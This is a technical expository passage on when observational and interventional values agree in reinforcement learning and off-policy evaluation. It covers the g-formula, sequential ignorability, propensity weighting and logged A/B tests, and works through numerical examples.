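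Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, apply the distinction to robots that handle objects. They design a world model, a program that predicts the next state from the history and the action. When a robot arm pushes a block, the result depends on the block's mass and friction, which the robot can't see directly. Yang, Sun and Zhao ask when a model trained on recorded movements also correctly predicts what would happen if someone intervened to set the movement.

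Their answer rests on four assumptions. The first, consistency, is that the outcome on record after an action is the one that setting this action would have produced. The second is positivity. The third, modularity, is that an intervention replaces the mechanism that selects the action and leaves all the others alone. The fourth is that there is no hidden action confounding: given the history h, the action taken is independent of the state that would follow from setting any particular action. They then prove, for every history and action with a non-zero chance in the data, that

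P(s′ | h, a) = P(s′ | h, do(a))

The proof repeats the argument about weights, with the hidden physical properties in place of u. In the causal graph Yang and colleagues assume, the only arrow into the action comes from the history, so given the history, the action carries no information about mass or friction. The equation holds even if the robot is very uncertain about a block's mass.

The missing arrow is an assumption about how the data were produced, so a better model cannot make it true. If a person steered the arm by remote control and could see the blocks more clearly than the camera, the person's judgement of the blocks' weight could affect both the push and the recorded outcome. For such cases, Yang and colleagues recommend randomised exploration, recording the extra information, measuring proxies for it, or modelling the confounding explicitly.

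The equation covers the outcome of each action separately, so it doesn't show how the outcomes of different actions are related. Suppose two ways of pushing a pair of blocks each separate them half of the time. They may succeed in exactly the same situations, or one may succeed exactly when the other fails. The chance that switching from one to the other turns a success into a failure is 0 in the first case and one half in the second. Yang and colleagues show that recorded data cannot distinguish such cases. Choosing the action with the higher average outcome doesn't require knowing which case holds, but avoiding actions that might do harm in a particular situation does.

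### Policies that the learner could have followed

These examples all turn on whether the learner has access to the information that the behaviour policy used. Schulte and Poupart turn this into a general condition. They call a policy executable with a given set of observations if, given the observations and actions so far, the hidden part z of the state makes no difference to the probability of the next action:

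π(a | z, past and present observations, past actions) = π(a | past and present observations, past actions)

Schulte and Poupart prove that if the learner could carry out the behaviour policy (the policy that produced the data) using only what it observes, then the observational and interventional values are equal for rewards, transitions and Q-values. In the journal version of the work, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), they treat whether the learner could do this as the central question for the whole field.

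The proof first rules out redundant arrows, so that every direct cause of the action makes some difference to its probability. If a hidden variable were a direct cause of the action, the probability of the action would depend on it, and the policy would not be executable. So the learner observes all the direct causes, apart from the agent's beliefs about the hidden part of the state. These beliefs pose no problem, because they depend on the hidden state only through the agent's observations, and the learner can work them out from the history. The result about direct causes then implies that rewards and transitions are the same under seeing the action and intervening on it, and by the Bellman equation the Q-values are the same too.

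The learner can use the theorem without a causal graph of the environment, provided it observes everything the behaviour policy used to choose the action. It may also observe more, as long as the extra observations are not effects of the action. According to the journal version, executable behaviour policies are typical when an agent learns about the policy it is following or explores an environment for itself, but not when it has only records of a partially observable process or imitates a demonstrator who sees more than it does. The claim about exploration relies on the substantial assumption that an agent knows the causes of its own actions.

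The hockey example shows what the condition means in practice. Close to the goal, there are four equally likely cases:

| Player | Goalkeeper | Does the player shoot? | Would a shot score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | Yes | No |
| Healthy | Injured | Yes | Yes |
| Injured | Healthy | No | No |
| Injured | Injured | No | No |

A healthy player knows they are healthy, so only the first two rows are possible for them. The player shoots in both and scores in one, so the observed chance of scoring is 1/2. If somebody ordered the player to shoot, the same two rows would be possible and the chance would still be 1/2. The player can execute the behaviour policy, which is to shoot exactly when close to the goal and healthy.

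It is not executable for a coach who sees only positions, so the coach's two values differ, as they did earlier. The value is 1/2 when the coach sees a shot and 1/4 when the coach orders one. When ordered to shoot, players who would have shot anyway score half of the time, and players who would have held back never score. The 1/4 is the average over both groups.

In slides for a talk on this work, Schulte and Poupart describe a coach who copies a rival team's close shots. His players score half as often, and he wrongly concludes that they must be worse than the rivals.

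Seeing an action and intervening on it give the same value if the observer can carry out the agent's policy, but they can also agree when the observer can't. In a variant of the model, a player's health still determines whether they shoot but no longer affects whether a shot goes in. The coach still can't carry out the player's policy, but the chance of scoring is now 1/2 whether the coach sees the shot or orders it. A hidden cause of the action that affects nothing else works like the private die.

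In the preprint's other example, which Schulte and Poupart adapt from earlier work on imitation, a self-driving car learns from drone recordings of human drivers. The recordings show where the cars are but not their tail lights. Human drivers brake when they see the tail light of the car in front, so the tail light affects both the decision to brake and the risk of an accident.

Suppose the car in front brakes 10% of the time, the human driver brakes whenever it does and never otherwise, and failing to brake would cause a crash in half of these cases. In the recordings, drivers who kept going never crashed, so keeping going looks safe, but a car that always kept going would crash in 5% of cases. Adding the tail lights to the recordings would remove the bias, but positivity would still fail because no human driver kept going when the car in front braked.

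The learner should leave out the brake light of its own car. Braking turns the light on, but if the recordings are too coarse to separate the two events, the light appears to be part of the situation in which the driver chose to brake. A learner that conditions on it is conditioning on an effect of the action. Schulte and Poupart note that knowing about the car in front and its tail light is enough for the decision to brake.

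## What must hold when actions follow one another?

A learner that records everything the behaviour policy used gets the right value for each single action, given the history up to that point. But many decisions concern a plan of several actions, such as one drug now and another in a month. Averaging the outcomes of people whose treatment matched the plan can give the wrong value, even with complete records of what influenced each choice, because later actions often respond to the effects of earlier ones.

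James Robins met this problem in studies of workers exposed to dangerous substances. Workers whose health fails tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, so the people with the longest exposure are often the healthiest. Adjusting for whether a worker has left does not reliably fix this, because the substance may itself have caused the illness that made the worker leave. In his 1986 paper *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, Robins pointed out that standard analyses can then underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust. He applied his own method to copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found that exposure increased deaths from all causes and from lung cancer, an effect the standard methods did not detect.

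### A symptom between two treatments

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 people, half have a hidden frailty. All the frail people have a bad outcome and nobody else does, whatever treatments they get. A fair coin decides who gets the first treatment. A symptom then appears in all the frail people who did not get that treatment, and in nobody else. Doctors then give a second treatment to 90% of the people with the symptom and 10% of the people without it.

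| First treatment | Symptom | People | Frail people | Got second treatment | Did not get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 500 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| No | No | 500 | 0 | 50 | 450 |
| Yes | No | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 900 |

The plan (0,1) means withholding the first treatment and giving the second, and the other three plans are written the same way. Neither treatment affects the outcome, so the risk would be 0.5 if everyone followed the same plan, whichever it was. But in the records, 450 of the 500 people who followed (0,1) were frail, so their risk was 0.9. Only 50 of the 500 who followed (0,0) were frail, so their risk was 0.1. The second treatment looks very dangerous because the doctors gave it mostly to people whose symptom had revealed their frailty.

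Suppose the learner now fits one regression that predicts the outcome from both treatments and the symptom. It fits every group in the table exactly, with a coefficient of 1 for the symptom, 0 for the second treatment and 0.5 for the first. The 0 is correct, but the 0.5 is wrong, since the first treatment has no effect on the outcome. This happens because the symptom is a collider, an effect of both the first treatment and frailty. Among people without symptoms, those who did not receive the first treatment cannot be frail, but those who received it may well be.

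The learner therefore has to condition on the symptom when valuing the second treatment, but must not condition on it when valuing the first. No single regression can meet both requirements, whichever variables it includes.

### Potential outcomes and sequential ignorability

Robins used potential outcomes to state what a learner needs here. A person's potential outcome Y(a₁, a₂) is the outcome the person would have after receiving a₁ and then a₂. With two yes-or-no treatments, each person has four potential outcomes, and the records can contain only the one for the treatments the person actually received. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin had worked with potential outcomes for single treatments, and Robins extended them to treatments that vary over time (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*).

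The interventional value of the plan, E[Y | do(a₁), do(a₂)], is E[Y(a₁, a₂)], the average of Y(a₁, a₂) over the whole population. To relate observed outcomes to this value, we assume consistency, which means that the observed outcome of anyone who received a₁ and a₂ is Y(a₁, a₂).

Write A₁ and A₂ for the treatments that people received, and L for what the learner records between them, such as the symptom. Sequential ignorability is the requirement that at each step, the action is independent of the potential outcomes given the recorded history. With the sign ⊥ for "is independent of", this means that for every plan and every value l:

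Y(a₁, a₂) ⊥ A₁

Y(a₁, a₂) ⊥ A₂, given A₁ = a₁ and L = l

Both lines also condition on anything the learner recorded before the first action. They require that people who got a treatment would have the same prospects under a fixed plan as people who did not, which can hold even when the treatment works.

Both lines hold in the example because a coin decided the first treatment, and the second depended only on the symptom and chance. They also hold in a sequential randomised trial, where researchers assign each treatment at random but let the odds depend on what has happened so far. When such a trial has two yes-or-no treatments with a yes-or-no result between them, Robins regarded it as five trials: the original, and one at the second step for each of the four combinations of first treatment and result. Someone who studies records instead of running a trial tries to collect enough in L to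 make the records resemble these five trials, but Richardson and Rotnitzky note that one can never be certain of having succeeded.

The assumption has several other names, including "no unmeasured confounding" and "sequential exchangeability". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that using machine learning terms does not make the assumption hold. Calling a method off-policy means only that the policy under study differs from the one that produced the data. Inferring what the new policy would cause also requires consistency and sequential exchangeability.

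### The g-formula

With these assumptions, we can calculate the value of a plan from the records in four steps.

1. People who got a₁ have the same potential outcomes, on average, as everybody else, so E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = E[Y(a₁, a₂) | a₁].
2. Splitting this group by what happened next gives Σ_l P(l | a₁) × E[Y(a₁, a₂) | a₁, l].
3. Among people with the same a₁ and l, those who got a₂ have the same potential outcomes, on average, as those who did not, so we can add a₂ to the condition: Σ_l P(l | a₁) × E[Y(a₁, a₂) | a₁, l, a₂].
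4. By consistency, Y(a₁, a₂) is the observed outcome in this last group.

The result is Robins's g-formula:

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ_l P(l | a₁) × E[Y | a₁, l, a₂]

Averaging the outcomes of everyone who followed the plan amounts to a slightly different sum:

E[Y | a₁, a₂] = Σ_l P(l | a₁, a₂) × E[Y | a₁, l, a₂]

Only the weights differ, as they did for a single choice. The g-formula weights each value of L by how common it is after the first action, and the second sum weights it by how common it is among people who received both actions. In the example, half of the people without the first treatment develop the symptom, but 90% of those who then got the second treatment had it. The g-formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for the plan (0,1), whereas the simple average gave 0.9. The weights and risks are the same for (0,0), so the result is also 0.5. Nobody has the symptom after the first treatment,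 and both remaining plans have a risk of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

At each step, given the history, observing the action and setting it give the same value. Half of the people who got the first treatment had the bad outcome, and half of all people would have it if everyone got that treatment. Among people with the symptom, the risk is 1 whether they got the second treatment or somebody made them take it. The two values differ only when the learner conditions on the whole plan, because the second action is then evidence about the symptom.

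The third step also needs positivity. If the doctors had given the second treatment to everyone with the symptom and to nobody else, the records would contain no one who followed (0,1) without the symptom, and the formula would include an average over zero people.

For longer plans, the same argument repeats at every step, and the formula contains one factor P(l | earlier history) for each observation between actions. These factors remain after deleting the factor for every action from the probability of a complete case, which is how the do-operator worked for one action. Richardson and Rotnitzky point out that the notation is also nearly the same. Robins wrote the distribution of the outcome under a plan with "g =" followed by the plan, and Pearl later replaced "g =" with "do".

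The letter g stands for generalised treatment regimes, which include rules that react to what happens. For a rule that reacts, the fixed a₂ in the formula becomes g(l), the action that the rule prescribes after l. One such rule gives HIV patients a drug at first and continues it only if their CD4 immune cell count is still low. With two yes-or-no treatments and one yes-or-no observation between them, there are four fixed plans and four rules that react. Richardson and Rotnitzky remark that the best rule for using a drug almost always reacts, since doctors must stop the drug when it becomes toxic.

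### Working backwards to the Bellman equation

The number of possible histories grows quickly. With one yes-or-no observation before each of ten yes-or-no actions, there are more than 500,000 histories by the time of the tenth action. Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, organise the calculation by starting at the end. Let f(h) be the outcome to expect after history h if a policy π chooses all later actions. When the last action is over, f(h) is the average recorded outcome after h. From there, two steps alternate until nothing remains of the history:

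f(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) × f(h, a)

f(h, a) = Σ_o P(o | h, a) × f(h, a, o)

The first step uses the policy under evaluation, and the second uses the records. For a fixed plan, substituting these lines into one another gives back the g-formula. The lines are also the V and Q of the Bellman equation for an undiscounted problem whose only reward comes at the end. Dawid and Didelez show that the calculation remains valid for any outcome computed from the recorded sequence, so if there are rewards along the way, the learner can use the discounted total reward as the outcome.

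So far, the "state" in the Bellman equation is the entire history. Now suppose that a shorter summary s of the history is enough to predict the next reward and the next summary, and that the policy uses only s. At the last step, the value of an action is its expected reward, which depends on the history only through s. At the step before, the value is

Q(h, a) = E[R | s, a] + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

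and nothing on the right depends on the rest of the history either. Repeating the argument back to the first step shows that the ordinary Bellman equation over states gives the same values as the g-formula over histories. Bareinboim and colleagues describe the existence of such a summary as the assumption behind Markov decision processes. Sequential ignorability remains a separate requirement, as Zhang and Bareinboim's physician example showed.

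In the example, the state must include the first treatment as well as the symptom, because being free of the symptom is evidence against frailty only for people who did not get that treatment. Suppose the state is the symptom alone. Of the 1,500 people without the symptom, 500 are frail, so their risk appears to be 1/3. Working backwards, the learner gets a risk of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 2/3 for withholding the first treatment and 1/3 for giving it, when both should be 0.5. The treatment seems to halve the risk, whereas the regression made it look harmful.

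Robins worked out this backward method in 1989, unaware that the mathematician Richard Bellman had published it decades earlier. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Robins thought the method would be of only theoretical interest for finding the best treatment rules from epidemiological records, because the estimation was so difficult.

### Back-door paths for a whole plan

The back-door criterion extends to plans. In *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables*, Pearl and Robins (2013, dating from 1995) take the actions one at a time. For each action, the learner needs a set of recorded variables that the action does not affect. Together with the earlier actions and the sets chosen for them, these variables must block every back-door path from the action to the outcome. Before checking this, one removes the arrows into later actions, because the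 plan will set those actions from outside.

In the example, the first treatment needs no set because only the coin toss points into it. For the second, conditioning on the symptom blocks the path through the frailty. Because each action has its own set, the learner can use the symptom for the second treatment and leave it out for the first, where it would mislead.

Pearl and Robins use an example in which doctors prescribe bactrim to AIDS patients at two times. The drug prevents PCP, a common infection in these patients. The doctors base the first dose on the patient's earlier episodes of PCP, which are not in the records, and the second on the first dose and any PCP since then. A patient's hidden immune status affects both the later PCP and survival.

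The learner never sees the reason for the first dose, but can still value any plan that fixes both doses in advance. Once the plan sets the second dose, the only back-door path from the first dose to survival is

first dose ← earlier PCP → later PCP ← immune status → survival

Later PCP is a collider on this path, so it blocks the path as long as the learner doesn't condition on later PCP at the first step. The learner does condition on it at the second step. Pearl and Robins therefore arrive at the same formula as before, with later PCP in place of l.

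Dawid and Didelez show that in this example, the formula works only if the second dose does not depend on the later PCP. To estimate the value of a rule such as "give the second dose only if PCP has returned", the learner must know how often PCP would return if everyone got the first dose. Estimates of this from the records are biased, because earlier PCP influences both the first dose and the chance of a relapse. In terms of potential outcomes, what happens to a patient under the rule depends on whether their PCP returns, so the first dose must be independent of that as well. Robins's stronger version of sequential ignorability requires this, but the version used in the four steps above does not.

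Richardson and Rotnitzky describe a similar case from Robins's work on formaldehyde, which irritates the eyes. Rubber workers with sensitive eyes could choose a job without exposure when hired, and they were also more likely to quit. The g-formula still gives the right mortality under a fixed exposure plan, although neither of its two factors has a causal meaning on its own.

The criterion of Pearl and Robins is sufficient but not necessary. They also show that checking it does not require searching through all possible sets. If any choice of sets meets the criterion, then one particular choice does too. For each action, that choice includes every recorded variable that the action does not affect and that is a direct or indirect cause of the action or the outcome once the arrows into later actions are removed.

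### Stability between regimes

Instead of using potential outcomes, Dawid and Didelez compare regimes, the different ways actions might come about, such as doctors using their own judgement or a hospital enforcing a rule. Their condition, stability, requires that, given the earlier observations and actions, each new observation, including the final outcome, has the same probability in every regime considered. This is the equation that Yang and colleagues proved for robots, applied at every step.

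Dawid and Didelez prove that consistency and sequential ignorability imply stability, if ignorability covers all later observations as well as the outcome. They consider stability more general because it doesn't assume that a person has definite outcomes under treatments they never received.

They also show two ways stability can hold despite hidden variables. In the first, the hidden variables don't influence the actions once the recorded history is known, as in the example with the symptom. In the second, the hidden variables may influence the actions, but they don't affect later observations once the history is known. Both arguments assume that stability would hold if the learner could see the hidden variables too.

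That assumption can fail for reasons unrelated to confounding. Dawid and Didelez give the example of an experiment that selects pupils for extra tutoring at home. The selected pupils and their families face procedures and expectations that would probably be different if the pupils had asked for the tutoring. Complete records of why pupils ask for tutoring would not remove this difference. Since stability is a relation between regimes, data from only one of them cannot establish it.

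### Estimating the formula from limited data

The example with 2,000 people used exact proportions. With real records, L may contain dozens of measurements, and the learner has to fit statistical models for both factors of the g-formula. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe a difficulty that Robins called the null paradox. When the treatments have no effect, the result of the formula doesn't depend on the plan, but its factors usually do.

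In the example, the first treatment lowers the chance of the symptom from 0.5 to 0 and raises the risk among people without the symptom from 0 to 0.5. These changes cancel exactly. Common models such as logistic regression generally cannot reproduce this cancellation, so a small spurious effect remains. With enough data, a statistical test is almost certain to detect this effect and reject the true hypothesis that the treatments do nothing.

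Robins developed further methods partly in response, including some that use the probabilities with which people received their treatments. Other researchers calculate the g-formula differently. *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time* (2024) uses a neural network to fit a series of regressions, from the last step to the first, and needs no model of how the observations are distributed.

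In the example, the learner would first predict the outcome from the first treatment, the symptom and the second treatment. Among the people who did not get the first treatment, the prediction for the plan (0,1) is 1 for those with the symptom and 0 for the others, whatever second treatment they got. These predictions average 0.5, which the learner finds without estimating how common the symptom is. But later regressions use earlier predictions as data, so errors can accumulate. *DeepBlip* (2025) notes that this nested structure easily passes a badly specified model's error from step to step, which can cause bias and high variance.

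### Programs that value whole sequences of actions

The same mistake occurs in learning programs that predict the result of a sequence of actions without predicting the observations in between. Skipping these observations saves a lot of computation when they are images, for example. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the mistake using an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal chances. Hugging the teddy bear is worth 1, hugging the grizzly −0.5, and running away 0.

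The plan "visit the forest, then hug" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But suppose the agent's records come from a policy that hugs 90% of teddy bears and 10% of grizzlies. Then 90% of the recorded hugs involve a teddy bear, and the average reward after the sequence "visit, hug" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. If the agent could also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, a program that relied on this average would send it into the forest, where it could expect only 0.5 even if it looked at the bear before deciding whether to hug.

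The agent saw the bear each time, so the bear is a confounder only for the model, which leaves it out. Rezende and colleagues propose giving the model an intermediate quantity through which the agent's observations affect its action. This blocks the back-door path without requiring the model to predict whole images.

Some recent methods estimate values for whole blocks of actions, which the agent then carries out without reacting to what happens in between. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) analyses the resulting bias under weak open-loop consistency, which roughly requires that carrying out the recorded blocks without reacting leads to nearly the same states as in the records. Under this condition, the bias is bounded for a policy that copies the recorded blocks, but a policy that picks blocks by their learned values may still perform arbitrarily badly in the worst case.

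The example with the symptom also shows why choosing the plan that looks best is riskier than copying the recorded behavior. If people follow the four plans in the same proportions as in the records, the observed risks average to the correct 0.5. A learner that instead chooses the plan with the lowest observed risk picks (0,0), which has an observed risk of 0.1 but a true risk of 0.5.

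## Does it help to know how logged actions were chosen?

In the examples so far, a learner corrected the bias in its records by conditioning on whatever had influenced the choice. Records often lack this information. But if a computer program chose the action, it may have stored the probability of that choice. A website might log that it showed a visitor an advert with probability 0.05, without saving the facts about the visitor that determined the probability. This probability, called the action's propensity, can be enough to calculate the interventional value.

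### Weighting by the inverse of the propensity

Inverse propensity weighting divides each recorded outcome by the propensity of the action taken. If someone had a one in ten chance of smoking and did smoke, their outcome counts ten times, because on average nine similar people abstained for each one who smoked. With N records, the estimated value of action a is

Estimate(a) = (1/N) × Σ Y / p, summing over the records in which the action was a

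where Y is the outcome in a record and p the propensity. To value a whole policy π, the learner uses all the records and multiplies each outcome by π(a | x) / p instead.

To see why this works, let z stand for everything the choice depended on, apart from pure chance such as the roll of a die. A record with inputs z contributes Y / P(a | z) if the action was a, and nothing otherwise. The average contribution of such records is

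P(a | z) × E[Y | z, a] / P(a | z) = E[Y | z, a]

Since z contains every direct cause of the action apart from the die, this equals E[Y | z, do(a)], by the result about direct causes. The action does not change z, so averaging over z gives the interventional value for the whole population:

Σ_z P(z) × E[Y | z, do(a)] = E[Y | do(a)]

The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the data collection is the interventional value. The learner uses P(a | z) but not z itself, so z doesn't need to be stored. The proof requires P(a | z) to be above zero for every z, because it divides by that probability.

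### Full and average propensities

Suppose a log of the 1,000 people in the smoking example records who smoked, who got cancer and how likely each person was to do what they did. It doesn't record cravings or lesions.

| Recorded propensity | Smokers | Expected cancers | Weight | Weighted cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 208 | 75.2 | 1.25 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 4.6 | 10 | 46 |

The weighted cancers add up to 140, so the estimated chance of cancer is 140/1,000 = 0.14, which is the interventional value. For abstainers, the propensities are 0.2 and 0.9, and the estimate is again 0.14. The plain average among smokers is still 79.8/282 = 0.283. Knowing the propensities lets the learner calculate the interventional value, but it doesn't make the observational value equal to it.

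If nobody stored the propensities, an analyst might estimate them from the log. Since 282 of the 1,000 people smoked, the analyst would use 0.282 for every smoker and get 79.8/0.282 = 283 weighted cancers, a chance of 0.283, which is the observational value. In general, weighting by the average propensity P(a | x), where x includes only what was logged, gives E[Y | x, a] for each x, by the same cancellation as in the proof. If E[Y | x, a] is biased, so is the weighted estimate, and a larger log reduces the estimate's variance but not its bias.

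The full propensity, by contrast, reflects everything the choice depended on, so a learner who has it can also make the two values agree by treating it as part of x. For example, among people whose chance of smoking was 0.8, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to get cancer, because within this group whether someone smokes gives no further information about what set that chance.

*Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy, 2019) shows the effect of weighting on a data set about kidney stones. Surgery cured 93% of patients with small stones and 73% of those with large ones, compared with 87% and 69% for a small puncture. But surgeons operated mostly on large stones, which are harder to cure, so the overall cure rate was 78% for surgery and 83% for the puncture. Ma and colleagues hid the stone sizes and treated the doctors' choices as random draws with recorded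 propensities, 0.24 for surgery on a small stone and 0.77 on a large one. Weighting by these propensities gives a cure rate of 83.3% for surgery. The same calculation gives about 78% for the puncture, so the ranking reverses.

A standard check on a log is that the weights for any action or policy should average 1 over all the records, but this doesn't distinguish full propensities from average ones. In the smoking example, which has 1,000 people, the weights from the full propensities sum to 208 × 1.25 + 74 × 10 = 1,000, and those from the average propensity sum to 282/0.282 = 1,000. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that weights based on average propensities always pass.

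They also give an example in which half of all users give the first of two items a reward of 1, the other half give it 0, and everyone gives the second item 0.7. The recommender knows each user's taste and shows the item that user prefers 90% of the time. The first item would average 0.5 if everyone saw it, but it averages 0.9 in the log. Each item has an average propensity of one half, and weighting by it leaves the first item's estimate at 0.9, above the second item's 0.7. The estimates rank the items correctly only if the recommender shows users their less preferred item more than 30% of the time.

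The propensity a program stored when it chose an action may not be the full propensity. Ma and colleagues mention human operators who occasionally override the program's decision. If they do so because of something that also affects the outcome, the stored propensity leaves out part of how the action was chosen. A learner that can bound how far the stored propensities are from the full ones can still get a range for the value.

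### Randomised choice

Suppose a lottery had decided who smoked, giving everybody the same probability of 0.282. The full and average propensities would be identical, the lesion would be equally common among smokers and abstainers, and the plain average would be 0.14. More generally, the observational and interventional values agree given x whenever the program chose at random with probabilities that depended only on x. The program may favour some actions, as long as the learner conditions on whatever made it do so.

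When the designer of a recommender sets each item's probability from the observed context and a random draw picks the item, there is no hidden confounding by construction, as Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) note in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. Records of other people's choices cannot provide that guarantee. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy produced.

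The most common form of randomised choice on websites is the A/B test, in which a lottery sends each visitor to one of two versions. The usual estimate is the difference between the average outcomes of the two groups. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, treats the whole test as a single logging policy with known probabilities. If p is the share of visitors who get version π and the rest get version π′, the probability of showing item a is

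p × π(a | x) + (1 − p) × π′(a | x)

and the weight for the difference between the versions is π(a | x) − π′(a | x) divided by this probability. When both versions would show a visitor the same item, the weight is 0, because that visitor's reaction says nothing about the difference. If the test splits visitors evenly and the versions always agree for 90% of them, only the other 10% count, each with a weight of 2 or −2. The usual comparison gives all visitors these weights. Jeunen's estimate would therefore have roughly a tenth of the variance if outcomes vary equally in both groups. He proves that, with the best constant subtracted from the outcomes, its variance is never larger than that of the usual comparison.

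### Actions that had no chance

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, so every recorded action has a full propensity of 1. Weighting by 1 doesn't change the outcomes. In the clinic example, where age alone decided the drug, the estimated value of drug A is still 0, although 40% of all patients would recover if everyone took it.

Douglas and colleagues give a formula for this bias. The estimate falls short by the average reward that the new policy would earn from actions the logging policy never takes. In the clinic, this shortfall is the 40% of patients who would have recovered on A but never received it. The estimate for B is 0.3, which is correct, because the patients who never received B would not have recovered on it anyway. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) therefore requires the logging policy to have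 a non-zero chance of taking only those actions whose outcome is not zero. The paper also suggests meeting this condition by keeping every action's probability above some small minimum during data collection.

The check on the average weight does help here. The weights for drug A average 0.2 instead of 1 because only a fifth of the patients had any chance of getting it.

A log can also contain too much detail. A computer's random numbers come from a formula, so someone who knows its starting value can predict every choice, and given that value each propensity is 0 or 1. The useful propensity is the probability of the action given everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, but not the starting value.

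Many ranking systems are deterministic, and estimators that rely on randomness in the logging policy are then severely biased, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026). *Inverse Propensity Score based offline estimator for deterministic ranking lists* (2022) replaces that randomness with a model of how likely users are to look at each position in a list. In two experiments on industrial data, the estimates correlated strongly with live results but had a constant bias. The method assumes that the model is close to how users really behave. This assumption would have been unnecessary if the logging policy had been random with known probabilities.

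### Rare actions and long sequences

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one data set. In the smoking example, the 74 smokers without the craving stand in for 740 people, and only about five of them get cancer. One case more or less changes the estimate by 0.01. With 1,000 records, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the error, is 0.024. In an experiment that made all 1,000 people smoke, it would be 0.011. The log would need more than four times as many people to be as accurate.

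Ma and colleagues found a much worse case in a public log of adverts from Criteo. They estimated the click rate of a policy that picks adverts uniformly at random, and one of the log's 21 million records had a weight of 49,000. The estimate was 44.7 ± 2.1 per 10,000 in one part of the data and 52.6 ± 18.7 in the part that contained this record.

A designer who can choose the logging policy can reduce the variance. Douglas and colleagues show that if nothing is known about the rewards or the policy to be evaluated, choosing uniformly at random minimises the worst-case error. If both are known, the best probability of an action is proportional to

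π(a | x) × √r(a, x)

where π is the policy to be evaluated and r is the chance of a reward. Suppose users play one song 90% of the time when a service recommends it and another song 10% of the time, and the new policy recommends the popular song to 10% of users. The best logging policy recommends it to 25%. It gives a more accurate estimate than running the new policy itself, and users like its recommendations more.

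The problem grows when actions follow one another, because the propensity of a plan is the product of the propensities at each step. In the example with a symptom between two treatments, 500 people had the first treatment withheld and the second given. The 450 with the symptom had a propensity of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for this plan, where 0.5 is the coin's probability and 0.9 is the doctors'. The 50 without the symptom had a propensity of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. All of the 450 had the bad outcome and none of the 50 did, so the weighted risk is (450/0.45)/2,000 = 0.5. The g-formula gave the same, correct value, while the plain average was 0.9. Weighting works here because the propensity at each step is conditional on everything recorded up to that point, and sequential ignorability holds.

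If the logging policy tosses a coin between two actions at every step, only about one person in a thousand follows a given ten-step plan by chance, and that person gets a weight of 1,024. For a twenty-step plan, it is about one in a million. The same problem takes more steps to appear when the two policies are similar. If the new policy picks the first action with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the average squared weight is 1.04 after one step, about 50 after 100 steps and about 2,550 after 200.

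Some of this variance is unnecessary. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie and He, 2026) considers recommenders that pick a set of items one at a time, when only the final set affects the reward. Suppose the old policy picks song A then song B with probability 0.3, and B then A with probability 0.1, while the new policy swaps these probabilities. Weighting by the whole sequence gives weights of 1/3 and 3. But both policies recommend the set with probability 0.4, so its correct weight is 1. Summing over every order is slow for larger sets, since ten items have more than 3.6 million orders. Xie and He avoid this by merging partial sequences that contain the same items, which works if the next choice depends only on which items have been picked so far.

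### Weighted estimates and live tests

In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Criteo researchers Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) used 39 A/B tests covering hundreds of billions of product recommendations. The company had logged the probability of each ranked list it showed. For each test, they used only the old system's records to make a weighted estimate of how many more clicks the new system would get, then compared it with the difference in the live test.

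They had to drop the unbiased estimator because its variance was too high to support any decision, partly because there are almost 1.9 million possible actions, one for each way to rank five products out of twenty. They therefore capped all weights at 100, which lowers the variance but introduces a bias. In one test, no cap was satisfactory. The variance was low enough to detect a 1% improvement only with a cap below 100, but the bias was guaranteed to be small enough only with a cap above 10²³.

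The cap removes weight from the actions that the new system takes much more often than the old one, so the estimate tends to be too low. One remedy is to divide by the total of the capped weights instead of the number of records. The result can still be wrong when the cap affects some customers more than others. In an example from Gilotte and colleagues, registered customers make up 10% of the total, and the new system raises their average reward from 10 to 12, while the average for other customers stays at 1. The true overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1, but if the cap removes 30% of the weight for registered customers, the estimate is 1.8, so the new system wrongly appears worse than the old one. Correcting for the cap separately within groups of similar customers, or for each context, avoids this error.

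| Estimator, with weights capped at 100 | Correlation with live results | Share of false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for the cap | −0.15 | 0.64 |
| One correction for all records | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Separate corrections for groups | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Separate corrections for each context | 0.49 | 0.16 |

With only 39 tests, these correlations are uncertain by about 0.35 for the first and 0.13 for the last. Still, even the best estimator agreed only moderately with the live tests, although Criteo knew its own propensities. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) describes the usual practice as screening new systems with logged data and leaving the final decision to an A/B test.

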